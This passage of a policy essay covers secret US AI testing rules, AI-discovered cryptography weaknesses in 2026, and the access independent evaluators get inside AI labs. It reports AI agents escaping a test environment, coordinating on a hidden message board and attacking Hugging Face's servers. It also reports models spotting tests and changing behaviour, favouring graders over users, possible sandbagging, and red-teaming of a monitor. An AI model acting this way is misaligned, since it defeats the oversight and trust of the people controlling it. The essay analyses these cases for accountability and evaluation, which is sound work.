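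VandeHei approves of the cooperation and argues that the NSA is the only federal agency with the skill and staff both to test top models and to handle an encryption crisis. He may be right about encryption, but CAISI's work on ChatGPT Agent makes his claim about testing doubtful. A yearly count of the models agencies reviewed, delayed and refused would settle much of this without revealing any test, though with so few developers the agencies might have to group the figures to avoid identifying a model.

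### Secret tests and public rules

The administration has said little to defend its secrecy. The White House argued that parts of the evaluation need to stay secret and that national security tests could contain classified information, according to TechRadar's *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework*. The Daily Signal mentions a second defence, that the document is still evolving.

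A better argument for secrecy is that developers could cheat on tests they have seen. A model that scores below the threshold escapes review, so a developer that knows the questions might be tempted to train its model to fail them while leaving its other abilities intact. Disclosure could also help attackers. A task that measures whether a model can break into a power company's systems may contain a working method for doing so, and a foreign intelligence service might use detailed results to identify the model most worth stealing.

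These arguments don't apply to the rules. In *The White House’s Secret AI Testing Framework Threatens Trust and Innovation*, Londoño (2026) of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, accepts that evaluators should withhold details that could help someone carry out an attack, but sees no justification for hiding the definition of a covered model or the criteria for judging one. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, another think tank, told The Daily Signal that there may be good reasons to classify the benchmark, but none to hide how the programme works. In September a coalition letter to the president, ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), also accepted that officials might have legitimate reasons to withhold some portions.

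The fear of cheating is a particularly poor reason for hiding the framework, because the participating companies, which could train a model to pass or fail, already have it. Researchers, customers and Congress have no model to submit, so they could not cheat. An agency can publish a framework that is still evolving by dating each version and replacing it when the rules change.

Whether to publish the threshold is harder to decide. Londoño wants the definition public, while Protect Democracy left the classified thresholds out of its request. Publishing an exact score would help a developer stop just short of it, and the score would mean little to anyone who hadn't seen the test. A description in words would be safer and more useful. For example, officials could say that a model is covered if it can carry out a complete attack on a defended network without human help. A developer might still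 try to stay below that line, but if it did so honestly, its model would lack the ability that worried the government.

The parts of the process differ a good deal in how much harm publication could do:

| Part of the process | What the public can see | Likely harm from publishing it |
|---|---|---|
| Test tasks | Nothing | High, because tasks may contain attacks and developers could train on them |
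| Threshold for a covered model | Nothing | Moderate for exact scores, low for a description in words |
| Names of trusted partners | Only those that companies announce | Moderate, because of theft and commercial confidentiality |
| How officials choose partners | Nothing | Low |
| What participating developers must do | An outline in the order | Low |
| Legal basis | A general reference to the Constitution and laws | Hardly any |

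Londoño goes further and says that a framework that raises more questions than it answers is worse than no framework. That seems too strong, because he assumes that testing is meant to win public trust. The order is mainly about cyber defence, and a secret test can still catch a dangerous model or give defenders time to repair their software. His worry about favouritism is more persuasive. If officials clear one company's model in a week and hold another's for a month, outsiders who know neither the criteria nor the results can't tell whether the second model was more dangerous or officials favoured the first company.

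Secret rules can also waste the work of other testers. In July, OpenAI agents escaped their testing environment and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Within about six weeks, OpenAI and METR had each published a long account of what went wrong. Protect Democracy points out that evaluators working on this kind of failure cannot find out whether the government already tests for it. As a result, they may duplicate the government's work or leave a gap that each side thinks the other has filled.

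The UK AISI has been more open about its results. When it evaluated Claude Mythos Preview, it published the model's success rate on a simulated attack and the limits of the test, without giving instructions for the attack. The institute does not publish everything promptly, and Anthropic disclosed the institute's progress towards a universal jailbreak of Fable. The institute has an easier task than the NSA, because it does not decide who gets a model. But CAISI also published assessments of models' abilities until officials told it to stop, so the US government already had some practice at separating findings from test content.

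## The cryptography findings of late 2026

In the June dispute, Anthropic and the US government each held part of the evidence and argued over what it meant. In December 2026, AI developers and the government jointly held the evidence and asked everyone else to replace much of the internet's security because of a warning that outsiders could not check.

Encryption scrambles information so that only someone with the right key can read it. Most of the systems that protect the internet rely on mathematical problems that are easy to set but, as far as anyone knew, impractical to solve. Quantum computers, which are still experimental, could one day solve these problems, so cryptographers based post-quantum encryption on different ones that should resist quantum computers too. Cryptographers assume these problems are hard, but nobody has proved it, as AI Frontiers' *AI Could End Encryption as We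 Know It* explains, and the newer methods may also turn out to be insecure.

### From private reports to a public warning

VandeHei reports that in the private talks that began in the summer, Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google told the NSA and CAISI that they were progressing much faster than expected on mathematics that could help unlock encryption. He writes, again without naming a source, that the companies had not broken encryption but thought they plausibly could with enough computing power.

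The New York Times reported on 3 December that the NSA had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their work on cryptography and to let only small teams, coordinating closely with the agency, continue it. HeadTopics' *NSA asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause AI cryptography research* describes the request mainly as a limit on who could do the work, so "pause" may overstate what the agency wanted. VandeHei could not establish whether all the companies complied.

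The government published two statements on 2 December. In one, the NSA told operators of national security systems to speed up their move to post-quantum encryption immediately, because discoveries by AI companies and advances in quantum computing posed a "significant threat" to systems protecting sensitive information. Freedom Bunker's *Adversaries Are Already Collecting* (2026) reports that this release named no company or algorithm. In the other, the NSA, the Office of the National Cyber Director and the federal cybersecurity agency CISA said that recent AI advances "do not present an immediate and widespread threat" to the cryptography in use.

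Both statements can be true. A threat that is not both immediate and widespread could still be immediate for a few targets, or widespread but some years away. The statements also had different readers, and the operators of secret government networks have more to fear from a foreign spy agency than most people do.

Eight technology companies backed the call the same day. CBS News' *NSA urges agencies to strengthen defenses* lists Amazon, Anthropic, Apple, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI among the signatories. Two of the eight had made the discoveries, so the list is weaker evidence of broad expert agreement than it looks. The Straits Times' *Bitcoin hits two-year low as AI, quantum concerns rattle crypto* mentions private government briefings without saying who attended. If the other signatories had heard only a summary, their support shows that they trusted it or wanted a faster migration anyway.

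Ollie Whitehouse, chief technical officer of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, told the Financial Times that the discovery was new and valid but posed no immediate threat. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'* that Whitehouse's agency had learned of the discovery from the NSA. His assessment carries considerable weight if his staff checked the mathematics, but much less if they only heard the NSA's account.

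On 5 December the two companies confirmed they were the source. In a joint statement published by OpenAI, they said their researchers, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They said the findings did not affect the post-quantum standards set by NIST, the US standards institute, and were not an immediate threat to the public. They had restricted access to the findings and would not publish their methods or the exact dates of discovery. Without those dates, outsiders can't check the companies' claim that they reported the weaknesses promptly.

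Reuters has also reported possible rules on security clearances and a first look for the NSA.

| Point | Basis |
|---|---|
| OpenAI and Anthropic found weaknesses in cryptography now in use | Both companies confirm it; US agencies and a British official confirm that there were discoveries |
| NIST's post-quantum standards are unaffected | Both companies say so, but have not published the findings |
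| The NSA asked for a pause in research | Press reports; the companies' statement does not mention a request |
| The labs could plausibly break encryption with enough computing power | VandeHei, without a named source |
| Clearance rules and an NSA first look may follow | A Reuters report |
| Affected systems, methods, cost of an attack, dates of discovery | Undisclosed |

### Anthropic's lattice papers

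Many people confused the government's warning with a different set of findings that Anthropic had published two days earlier. Those four papers, published on 30 November, concern lattices, which are repeating grids of points, here in hundreds or thousands of dimensions. Two of NIST's post-quantum standards, ML-KEM and ML-DSA, are secure only if certain lattice problems are hard to solve.

The main paper gives an algorithm that would let a quantum computer solve some of these problems faster than known methods, but only for keys far larger than anyone uses. Running it would take more operations than there are atoms in the observable universe, according to Hindustan Times' *Are AI models putting cryptography at risk?*. Anthropic said the result lowered its long-term confidence in the structured lattices behind both standards. The other three papers raised its confidence in unstructured lattices.

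Outsiders could check this work. Eurasia Review's *When AI Makes News Faster Than Science Can Explain It* reports that Anthropic had shared it with several cryptographers on 16 November. A panel of 21 specialists, the Cryptography Incident Review Group, published an assessment on the day of release and recommended continuing the move to post-quantum encryption. Anthropic had been similarly open in July, when its *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described attacks on HAWK, a proposed post-quantum signature scheme, and on a shortened version of the widely used cipher AES. Neither attack affected any system in use. The withheld findings do concern cryptography in use, which is a sensible reason to withhold them and does not suggest that Anthropic has abandoned publication in general.

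Even a short period of secrecy about the harmless results caused alarm. On 26 November *Nature* asked whether AI had cracked internet encryption, and by the weekend rumours centred on RSA-2048, a common encryption method that the papers did not attack. The cryptocurrency entrepreneur Charles Hoskinson, who said he had been briefed, posted a hash of the main paper's title on 29 November. Someone had recovered the title by the next morning, according to thezvi's *AI Makes Breakthroughs in Cryptography*. Hoskinson had not added random data to the title before hashing it, so anyone could guess titles and check them against the hash.

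Critics blamed Anthropic for the panic. The review group may have added to it by announcing its existence before it had anything to report. Knodel (2026), in *How to Respond Not if but When Encryption Algorithms Are Put to the Test*, finds it ironic that people took evidence of coordination as evidence of catastrophe, and concludes that responsible communication sometimes means waiting. But a secret shared by a company, a government and a couple of dozen academics is likely to leak. Those involved could have prepared a short holding statement saying which systems were not at risk.

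The review group asked AI labs to tell cryptographers which attacks they had tried, which systems had resisted them and how much effort they had spent on each. This would be useful because a system that survives a long attack by a strong model deserves more trust. Publishing this information is harder when some attacks have succeeded, because a full list of the systems that survived would reveal which ones did not. OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed a small part of it when they said the NIST post-quantum standards were unaffected.

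### Acting on the warning

Bitcoin, which relies on an older method, elliptic-curve cryptography, fell by as much as 14% on 3 December. All digital tokens together lost about $170 billion in 24 hours, according to Hindustan Times' *AI Is Threatening to Swallow the Crypto Trade*. Bitcoin dropped further on 4 December, to $48,260, according to Los Angeles Times' *Why a cybersecurity scare sent bitcoin and other cryptocurrencies down sharply* (2026), though the NSA had not identified its cryptography as vulnerable. The Straits Times attributes investors' nervousness partly to the lack of detail, which is plausible, but knowing the details might have led them to sell even more.

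The lack of detail also left room for invention. The investor Martin Shkreli claimed that OpenAI had proved that ordinary computers can efficiently solve everything quantum computers can, which would be a disaster for most encryption in use. Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, denied it publicly. Such denials are useful only for a while, because once a company has denied several rumours, people will take its silence about the next one as confirmation.

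Browser makers acted without an explanation. Google's *Keeping HTTPS Connections Safe in Chrome* announced that from 15 March 2027 Chrome will stop trusting certificate authorities (the organisations that vouch for websites' identities) whose keys use an elliptic curve called P-256. Visitors to sites that depend on these authorities will see a full-page warning. Mozilla is also moving away from the curve. CNA's *Google, Mozilla move to ditch widely used cryptographic standard after NSA warning* reports that several cryptographers had pointed to P-256 after studying the NSA's wording, but neither the agency nor the two labs has confirmed that the curve is affected. Nadim Kobeissi, a cryptography consultant, saw no sign that the browser makers believed anyone could break P-256 in practice.

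Mozilla's *Accelerating our post-quantum transition* shows how the secrecy made planning harder for a defender. Mozilla had used Mythos Preview to repair Firefox earlier in the year, but nobody had told it what the findings were. Its engineers assumed that well-funded states might now be able to break at least one widely used system. They had to decide whether to move some parts of Firefox to stronger versions of the older methods for now or go straight to post-quantum ones. Someone who knew the findings could probably have told them which was better.

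Most organisations could act sensibly without seeing the evidence, because they already had reason to do what the NSA advised. Spies can store encrypted messages today and read them once they can break the encryption. ExecutiveGov's *NSA to Develop PQC Resources for National Security Systems* describes existing rules that require new commercial products for national security systems to support quantum-resistant methods from 2027, and that phase out by 2030 older systems that can't. Over half of Firefox's secure connections already used post-quantum encryption. The secret findings were needed only to justify the hurry. If the warning proves exaggerated, a bank that followed it will have paid for an upgrade somewhat early.

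Rushing does more harm where upgrades are difficult. The NSA wants operators to isolate and monitor systems they can't fix immediately, which could disrupt work that depends on them. Bitcoin has no central authority that can order an upgrade, so its users around the world would have to agree on one.

Eurasia Review compares the episode with asteroid 2024 YR4. In February 2025 the European Space Agency put the chance that it would hit Earth at 2.8%, then lowered it to 0.001% a week later after more observations. Eurasia Review recommends similar dated updates for cryptography that separate what is known from what is confidential and tell people what to do. Unlike cryptographers, astronomers could publish their data without making harm more likely. But the format would still suit the December warning well, and an update that changed only the advice would reveal little to an attacker.

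### The NSA's two jobs

The NSA both protects American communications and breaks codes, so a weakness it ought to report may also be useful to it. The best-known example is Dual_EC_DRBG, a method of generating the random numbers that computers use to make encryption keys. Freedom Bunker's *It's About Keeping It From You* (2026) recounts that documents leaked by Edward Snowden in 2013 showed the NSA had created the flawed generator and pushed it into a NIST standard. Reuters later reported that the agency had paid the security company RSA $10 million to make the generator the default in a popular toolkit. RSA denied ever trying to weaken its products.

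In outline, the generator keeps a secret number s and uses two published points on an elliptic curve, P and Q. It multiplies Q by s to get its output, and P by s to get the next secret number. Whoever chose the points could have known a number d for which P = dQ. Since d × sQ = sP, that person could multiply one output by d to get the next secret number, and then predict all later output.

Two Microsoft researchers, Dan Shumow and Niels Ferguson, pointed out this possibility in 2007. They could show that such a number existed, but not that anyone knew it, because the proof would have been in the NSA's files. NIST withdrew the generator only in 2014, after the leaks. The following year the House of Representatives voted 383 to 43 for an amendment by Thomas Massie, a Republican, that would have barred NIST from spending money to consult the NSA or the CIA on altering cryptographic standards,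 but the final bill left it out.

Dual_EC is a good reason to distrust bare assurances from the NSA, but the December warning is more credible than that history suggests. Anyone who follows it becomes harder to spy on through the undisclosed weaknesses, so the agency was giving up a possible codebreaking advantage. The agency also told the operators of America's secret systems to adopt the post-quantum standards, which would be a great risk if it knew of a flaw in them that a rival might find.

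New evidence has also weakened some suspicions about the agency. In the 1990s it supplied the unexplained starting values for several NIST elliptic curves, and people wondered for years whether it had chosen them to hide a weakness. In October 2026 Anthropic researchers traced them to an ordinary random number generator that used timestamps from 1997 and 1998. According to the cryptographer Filippo Valsorda, this rules out the best-known way of hiding a weakness in the curves, though one of the selection rules remains unexplained.

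The NSA's conduct before the warning is harder to judge. If VandeHei is right about the summer, the agency knew for months about progress on attacks that the public had not heard of. No public evidence suggests that it used any of them or rules out that it did. The reported request would add to the conflict of interest, because the research teams would keep a codebreaking agency informed of their work while the public knew nothing. An agency with no codebreaking role should at least receive the same reports. According to VandeHei, CAISI already received some.

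### Earlier controls on cryptography

The US government has tried to limit civilian cryptography before. In 1977 an NSA employee warned the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers that its conferences and journals might violate arms export rules. The agency said he had acted on his own, and researchers kept publishing. In 1978 the government imposed a secrecy order on George Davida, a professor in Wisconsin who had applied to patent an encryption device, but lifted it within months after protests. After a study group of academics and officials reported in 1981, researchers could voluntarily submit papers to the NSA for comment before publication.

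In the early 1990s the government classified strong encryption as a munition. Daniel Bernstein, a student at Berkeley, wanted to publish an encryption program called Snuffle online. The rules required him to register as an arms dealer and get a licence first, according to the news outlet SAN. He sued, and a federal judge ruled that code is speech protected by the First Amendment. In November 1996 President Clinton moved most commercial encryption to a less restrictive list.

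A panel of appeal judges went further in 1999 and found the limits on publishing unconstitutional. But the court withdrew that opinion to rehear the case, then never completed the rehearing because regulators had loosened the rules again. The case ended on procedural grounds a few years later. Bernstein therefore got most of what he wanted, but no final appeal ruling that would bind a later government.

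His case would probably help a researcher who wanted to publish a codebreaking method more than a company that wanted to release a model. SAN reports that papers and readable code probably have considerable constitutional protection, but that the legal status of model weights is much less certain. A compulsory ban on publishing mathematics would therefore be easier to challenge on free-speech grounds than the June order was.

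The 2026 dispute differs from Bernstein's case in two ways that favour the government. Bernstein wanted to publish a tool that protects messages, while the withheld findings could help someone read them. And OpenAI and Anthropic agree that their methods should stay secret, so they have no reason to sue.

The 1981 review scheme is the closest precedent for an NSA first look, if that means a look at research findings. That review was a courtesy because authors could ignore the agency's comments. A security clearance could bind researchers much more tightly, since people who hold one usually have to submit related writing for official review. An academic who accepted a clearance to check the labs' findings might later need permission to publish her own work.

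### Whether to slow the research

According to VandeHei, officials who want the research slowed fear that China could steal the results and use them to break encryption. The fear is reasonable, since the labs are responsible for their own security and a stolen method is easy to copy. A pause would limit how much there is to steal, but only better security can protect the findings the labs already have.

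The cryptographer and Turing Award winner Shafi Goldwasser wants careful disclosure but opposes slowing the research. In *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography, not less* (2026), she argues that nobody can assume such discoveries will stay within one country or a few labs. The privacy researcher Christopher Soghoian also opposes controls. Freedom Bunker quotes a social media user who said that, hours before news of the pause request broke, the Shanghai company MiniMax had extended an attack on the NSA cipher ARADI from five rounds of scrambling to eight. If the claim is true, Chinese labs are working on the same kind of problem, though this doesn't show that they are close to the American findings.

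Those who favour a delay can answer that defenders need time, even if rivals will eventually reach the same findings. A rule of thumb from the mathematician Michele Mosca helps to compare a delay with the alternatives. Suppose messages must stay secret for x years, migration takes y years, and an attacker will have a working method in z years. If x + y is greater than z, the attacker will be able to read some messages while they still need to be secret.

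For example, suppose messages must stay secret for five years (x), migration takes four years (y) and the attack arrives in seven (z). Messages sent in the first two years will no longer need secrecy when the attack arrives, and those sent after year four will be safe, so messages sent in years three and four are exposed. Delaying the attack by a year cuts this to one year of messages, and so does finishing the migration a year early. Defenders control the speed of migration, but a pause in American labs delays the attack only if no rival finds the method independently. This favours Goldwasser's position, unless theft is the most likely way for a rival to get the method.

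Research also helps defenders choose which systems to adopt. Matthew Green, a cryptographer at Johns Hopkins University quoted in Willison (2026), wrote in July that there could hardly be a better time for a powerful new publicly available way to test codes, because the world is choosing replacements now. A weakness is far easier to repair if it is found before everyone adopts a new system.

In their joint statement, OpenAI and Anthropic cite Goldwasser with approval and defend testing their models' codebreaking abilities as a way to give defenders time. They also announced stronger safeguards to stop their models from helping anyone develop new attacks on widely used cryptography. A filter that blocks attackers may also block academics who test the same systems in good faith, which would leave more of the research to the labs. The companies could limit this effect by giving independent cryptographers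 supervised access to the models. The review group that examined the lattice papers could check the withheld findings in confidence, or the labs might support their claims with a zero-knowledge proof that doesn't reveal a method.

The companies have set no date for publishing their methods. Anthropic promised details of most software flaws within 135 days of reporting them, but no single patch will repair the whole internet's cryptography. OpenAI and Anthropic expect to finish migrating their own systems in the first half of 2027, and many other organisations will take longer. The companies could commit now to reviewing the secrecy at fixed intervals with outside cryptographers, and to announcing each time whether they had extended it and why.

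## Independent evaluators with confidential access

Independent evaluators can inspect secret material about AI models and publish a judgement that customers, officials and voters can use without seeing the material themselves. A cryptographer who checks a withheld finding and vouches for it plays a similar role.

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) gives much the same reason for letting evaluators in: the company can't publish all its safety information, so it gives them deep access and has them publish evidence and reasoned conclusions.

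METR's review of Anthropic's August 2026 risk report shows what confidential access can add. In the public version, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research considerably, but by less than a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic was less sure in the private version. Its central estimate there was just below two, which it considered more likely too high than too low, but it also called a factor above two plausible. METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more. Anthropic's public statement wasn't false, but only someone who had read the private version could have pointed out how close the estimate was to two.

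An evaluator's favourable judgement is stronger evidence of safety if the public would also have heard an unfavourable one. Suppose an evaluator endorses a safe system 90% of the time and an unsafe one 20% of the time. Its endorsement multiplies the odds that the system is safe by 4.5. Suppose instead that a developer privately hires three such evaluators, each working separately, and publishes only a favourable report. At least one evaluator will endorse a safe system 99.9% of the time and an unsafe one 49% of the time, so a published endorsement multiplies the odds by only about two. If the public knew that the other two evaluators had refused, the odds would fall to about 7% of their original value.

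An evaluator's contract matters as much as the evaluator's skill. The contract determines who chooses and pays the evaluator, what it can inspect, whether the developer can redact or delay its report, whether readers learn of any redactions, and whether the evaluator can take a concern to a regulator.

### The terms at Anthropic and OpenAI

Infobae reports that Anthropic divides its evaluators into three tiers. In the lowest, groups such as SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies biological risks, carry out narrow reviews and need Anthropic's approval to publish. Evaluators in the middle tier get more information and can publish without approval. METR is the only evaluator in the top tier, which adds access similar to an employee's. A careless report on biology could do great harm, so Anthropic has a reason to read SecureBio's work before publication. But it could remove dangerous details without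 a veto over the conclusions.

OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* describes four agreements that differ in scope. Apollo will look for signs that models covertly work against their developers. METR will study misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, training in which a model learns from rewards. Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, will judge the quality of OpenAI's alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developer intends. Goodfire, a company that studies what happens inside models, will help monitor and debug training. According to ITPro, Goodfire's work is mainly for OpenAI's researchers, so Goodfire is more like a contractor than a representative of the public.

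The clearest comparison is between METR's terms at Anthropic and those of Apollo and Transluce at OpenAI. (A checkpoint is a copy of a model saved partway through training.)

| Term | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | Ongoing | Four months | Six weeks from early December |
| What it can inspect | Internal tools on a par with those of Anthropic's risk staff, but not customer data, privileged material or details of model architecture | Selected models and checkpoints, training data, test results and monitoring systems | A handful of models, raw chains of thought, selected alignment tests, transcripts and safety documents |
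| Talking to staff | Staff may share information as they would with a colleague | Staff approved by OpenAI | Researchers approved by OpenAI |
| What the developer may remove | Information in narrow, predefined categories | Confidential information, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable | Intellectual property, other non-public information, and all results on internal-only models |
| What readers may learn about removals | Whether METR thinks they were justified | How they affect the conclusions | Whether they meaningfully affected the conclusions |

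In each case the developer chose the evaluator. OpenAI also approves the individual Transluce employees who take part, and can screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. These are reasonable grounds, but a company could use them to turn away a known critic.

Funding creates less of a conflict of interest in these cases than it might for a typical auditor. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic laisse six experts examiner Claude de l'intérieur, mais impose des limites* reports that METR takes no funding from AI companies and is funded by donations and grants, including from UK AISI. By August, METR had secured around $71 million in commitments over six months. Transluce also accepts no payment for its pilot, though OpenAI covers its computing costs.

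The ban on publishing results about internal-only models is probably the harshest of OpenAI's terms. Transluce says in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* that it will examine at least one such model. Its findings will go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, while the public will read only about models already on sale. Since the most capable systems are often unreleased, the ban could keep the most important findings out of the public report.

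Transluce secured the right to ask for more access during the pilot, and it will publish what it requested, what OpenAI declined and how that affected its conclusions. This gives OpenAI a reason to agree to requests, because readers will wonder what it was protecting if it refuses.

The right to comment on redactions does not cover evidence that a company leaves out of its report altogether. When METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's report on sabotage risks from Opus 4.6, it read the full text and judged the redactions by their scope and the reasons given for them, among other criteria. But Anthropic's February report on automated research relied heavily on internal tests and a staff survey that it only summarised, and METR did not review whether leaving out that evidence was appropriate.

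OpenAI's rules on conversations may matter more than its rules on documents. Apollo cannot publish information based on what an employee says unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm it, Apollo may disclose that. If an employee OpenAI has not approved contacts Apollo, the assessors must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation, according to Boise State Public Radio. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to more people. That helps an assessor who already knows whom to ask for, but not an employee who wants to raise a problem without their managers finding out.

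OpenAI can also ask for a delay before publication. A few weeks would give it time to fix a flaw that attackers could use, but a longer delay could keep a warning unpublished until after the company had released the model.

Disputes in Transluce's pilot go first to its contact at OpenAI. Transluce can then take them to OpenAI's executives and the board committee, which is still part of OpenAI. METR can tell a regulator anything it is free to publish, and its president, Chris Painter, gave written testimony to the US Senate in September. But METR isn't free to publish the redacted passages, which a regulator would need most.

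The companies' first demands were stricter. According to Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews*, two people familiar with the talks said both companies were seeking strict editorial control over what evaluators published as late as 5 October, although both had endorsed editorial independence in September. Anthropic said this did not accurately describe all its discussions, and that evaluators it had worked with before controlled their own conclusions. It still reserved the right to approve reports by new evaluators. OpenAI said it was not seeking approval over the full text of reports.

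Both feared that evaluators would carry trade secrets to rivals. The fear has some basis, since METR disclosed two security incidents in 2026. In one, attackers stole a key to public models, and in the other they probed its infrastructure, though METR believes they reached no sensitive information. One person told Reuters that the measures under discussion included having the lab's employees watch evaluators work and banning evaluators from working inside two labs at once. If the ban applied to whole organisations, METR could not work inside both Anthropic and OpenAI at the same time, and the public would lose one of the few groups able to compare them.

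### Why Apollo wants to see training

Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) begins its argument for access to a model's internals and training with four questions about whether models try to subvert their own alignment, their successors' alignment or the controls on them. The questions are whether training encourages this, whether tests can provoke it, whether it happens when OpenAI's staff use the models, and whether anyone would notice the reasoning behind it.

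An outsider who can only query a finished model can try to find out whether tests can provoke subversion, but Apollo's other questions require more access. Apollo needs training data and checkpoints to learn what training encouraged, since checkpoints can show when a behaviour first appeared. It also needs records of internal use to learn what models did at work, and the models' raw reasoning to learn whether a monitor would catch subversion.

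Even test results are hard for outsiders to interpret, because models often recognise when they are being tested. Apollo Research says its earlier work with OpenAI showed that this awareness changes how models behave. Apollo also found that, as reinforcement learning progresses, models can increasingly favour satisfying the grader over doing what the user asked. If a well-behaved model passes a test 99% of the time, and a deceptive one recognises the test and passes it 90% of the time, a pass multiplies the odds that a model is well-behaved by only 1.1. Repeating the test helps little if the deceptive model recognises it every time.

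Deeper access makes it harder, but not impossible, for a model to pass an evaluation by adapting its behaviour to the test. A model's written reasoning may omit what drove its answer, and interpretability tools, which try to read a model's internal activity directly, cannot yet fully explain that activity. The case for deeper access is strongest for training records, because a finished model cannot change the records of how its developer trained it.

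### Four levels of assurance

When a company says its model was "independently assessed," readers cannot tell whether the assessor spent two days with the public product or a year inside the company. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage et al., January 2026) proposes rigorous third-party audits as a remedy. The auditor would have deep, secure access to non-public information, verify the developer's claims about safety and security, and judge its systems and practices against relevant standards. Such an audit covers more than model testing does, because a company with a well-behaved model may still protect it poorly against theft, or its managers may skip the safety reviews it promised.

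They propose four AI Assurance Levels, which rate how far readers can rely on an audit:

| Level | What the auditor does | What an outsider can conclude |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Examines particular systems for a limited time, relying heavily on what the company supplies | The claims survived an outside check, provided the company was candid |
| 2 | Sees more non-public information and examines the company's practices as well as its systems | The claims fit the company's records, and a large omission is less likely |
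| 3 | Works over a longer period with deeper access and depends less on the company's word | The company would have found it difficult to hide a serious problem |
| 4 | Verifies continuously, using methods designed to withstand deception | The claims hold even if the company tried to mislead the auditor |

Brundage and colleagues recommend level 1 as a baseline for frontier AI and level 2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. Level 4 is meant to be strong enough to support treaties between states that distrust each other, but nobody yet knows how to do such an audit. Reaching it would depend partly on technical ways to check a claim without exposing the secrets behind it.

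By these standards, Transluce's six weeks with a handful of models would probably count as level 1. METR's access at Anthropic looks more like level 2, although METR's work there focuses on risks from the models and may not cover everything Brundage and colleagues want an auditor to examine.

The scale rates the audit, not the company, so an auditor could establish with great confidence that a developer had accurately described its weak safeguards. The levels also don't provide standards to audit against, and Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) acknowledges that none yet exist for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report. AEF-1, a standard from the AI Evaluator Forum, is a modest start. Transluce will use it to document the conditions under which it worked.

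### METR's six days at OpenAI

In late July, after OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, METR published a list of questions that outside investigators should answer after such an incident, and of the access they might need.

OpenAI then let two METR staff and a researcher from another nonprofit investigate. According to Mother Jones, they had two days on site at first and returned twice, for six days in all. METR reported in August, in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (2026), that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another had communicated on an unsanctioned message board, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack. Their main motive seemed to be learning how the test was scored, rather than stealing the answers.

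Three people could not read the output of 1,200 agents in six days. They wrote that they "had to heavily delegate our analysis to AI agents". They said these agents had significantly worse judgement and reliability than human researchers. One of the three, Ryan Greenblatt, wrote afterwards that the agents often missed key details or were wrong, overconfident or hard to understand. He also said there were no good approaches yet for overseeing many AI agents that work together.

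Mother Jones fairly concludes that this was "not exactly a complete study", but an incomplete study with stated limits is more useful than a company's assurance. The number of agents involved is probably more reliable than the account of their motives, because the agents' messages record who took part, while motives have to be inferred from them. A second team with the same files could check both, which would be a good use of the broader access that OpenAI later promised.

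The investigation also covered only one incident. When California sued OpenAI in November, the state's attorney general described the attack as one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control", ITPro reports. METR had proposed a broad survey of OpenAI's internal incidents. Its first assessment under the November agreement covers misbehaviour in a single training run, though METR can set its own priorities within it. OpenAI acknowledges in a footnote to its announcement, quoted by thezvi, that this is "less expansive" than METR's proposal.

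In October METR published another study done at OpenAI, which suggests that longer visits are worthwhile. One METR employee and one from Redwood Research, a nonprofit AI safety lab, spent three weeks attacking the system OpenAI uses to catch misbehaving agents and found several new vulnerabilities.

### The dismissals at OpenAI

On 9 October OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for what it called a "breach of trust". According to the Associated Press's *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), the company said an investigation had found that they broke its policies on handling sensitive information. It said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

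The three dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its interests before safety. Korbak reported being told the problem was the way of communicating with METR, and said that talking to METR was the job. According to thezvi, all three had been closely involved with METR's report on the Hugging Face attack. In a letter, they expressed fear that the company's messages about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety.

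The two accounts could both be true. The researchers may have broken a rule, and that rule may have made frank conversation with an evaluator nearly impossible. An outsider could not judge whether OpenAI treated them fairly without knowing what they shared, what their instructions allowed and how the company had treated similar lapses. METR presumably knows some of this because it took part in the conversations.

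Whoever is right, employees who see colleagues lose their jobs over contact with METR will probably share less with the next assessor, even within the rules. Koch (2026), who helps AI whistleblowers and so is hardly neutral, argues in *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* that the firings expose the dangers of self-policing. The argument does not depend on the three being innocent, because a company that alone decides what counts as improper disclosure to its evaluator can punish people for helping that evaluator too much.

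Balesni has since written, in remarks quoted by thezvi, that in the week Balesni left OpenAI, external auditors were negotiating for small improvements in access that the company's chief executive had already promised in public. OpenAI could reduce both problems by publishing a list of what staff may tell an evaluator without asking first. Anthropic has a rough equivalent, in that its staff may tell METR anything outside a few named categories.

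### Auditors under the White House Accord

Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX promised the US government that they would allow independent outside review under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments signed with President Trump on 29 September 2026. Anthropic describes this as a pledge to partner with "independent external auditors or evaluators", while OpenAI says it agreed to independent assessments of its safety controls. An evaluator who only tests models would satisfy Anthropic's wording but might not satisfy OpenAI's.

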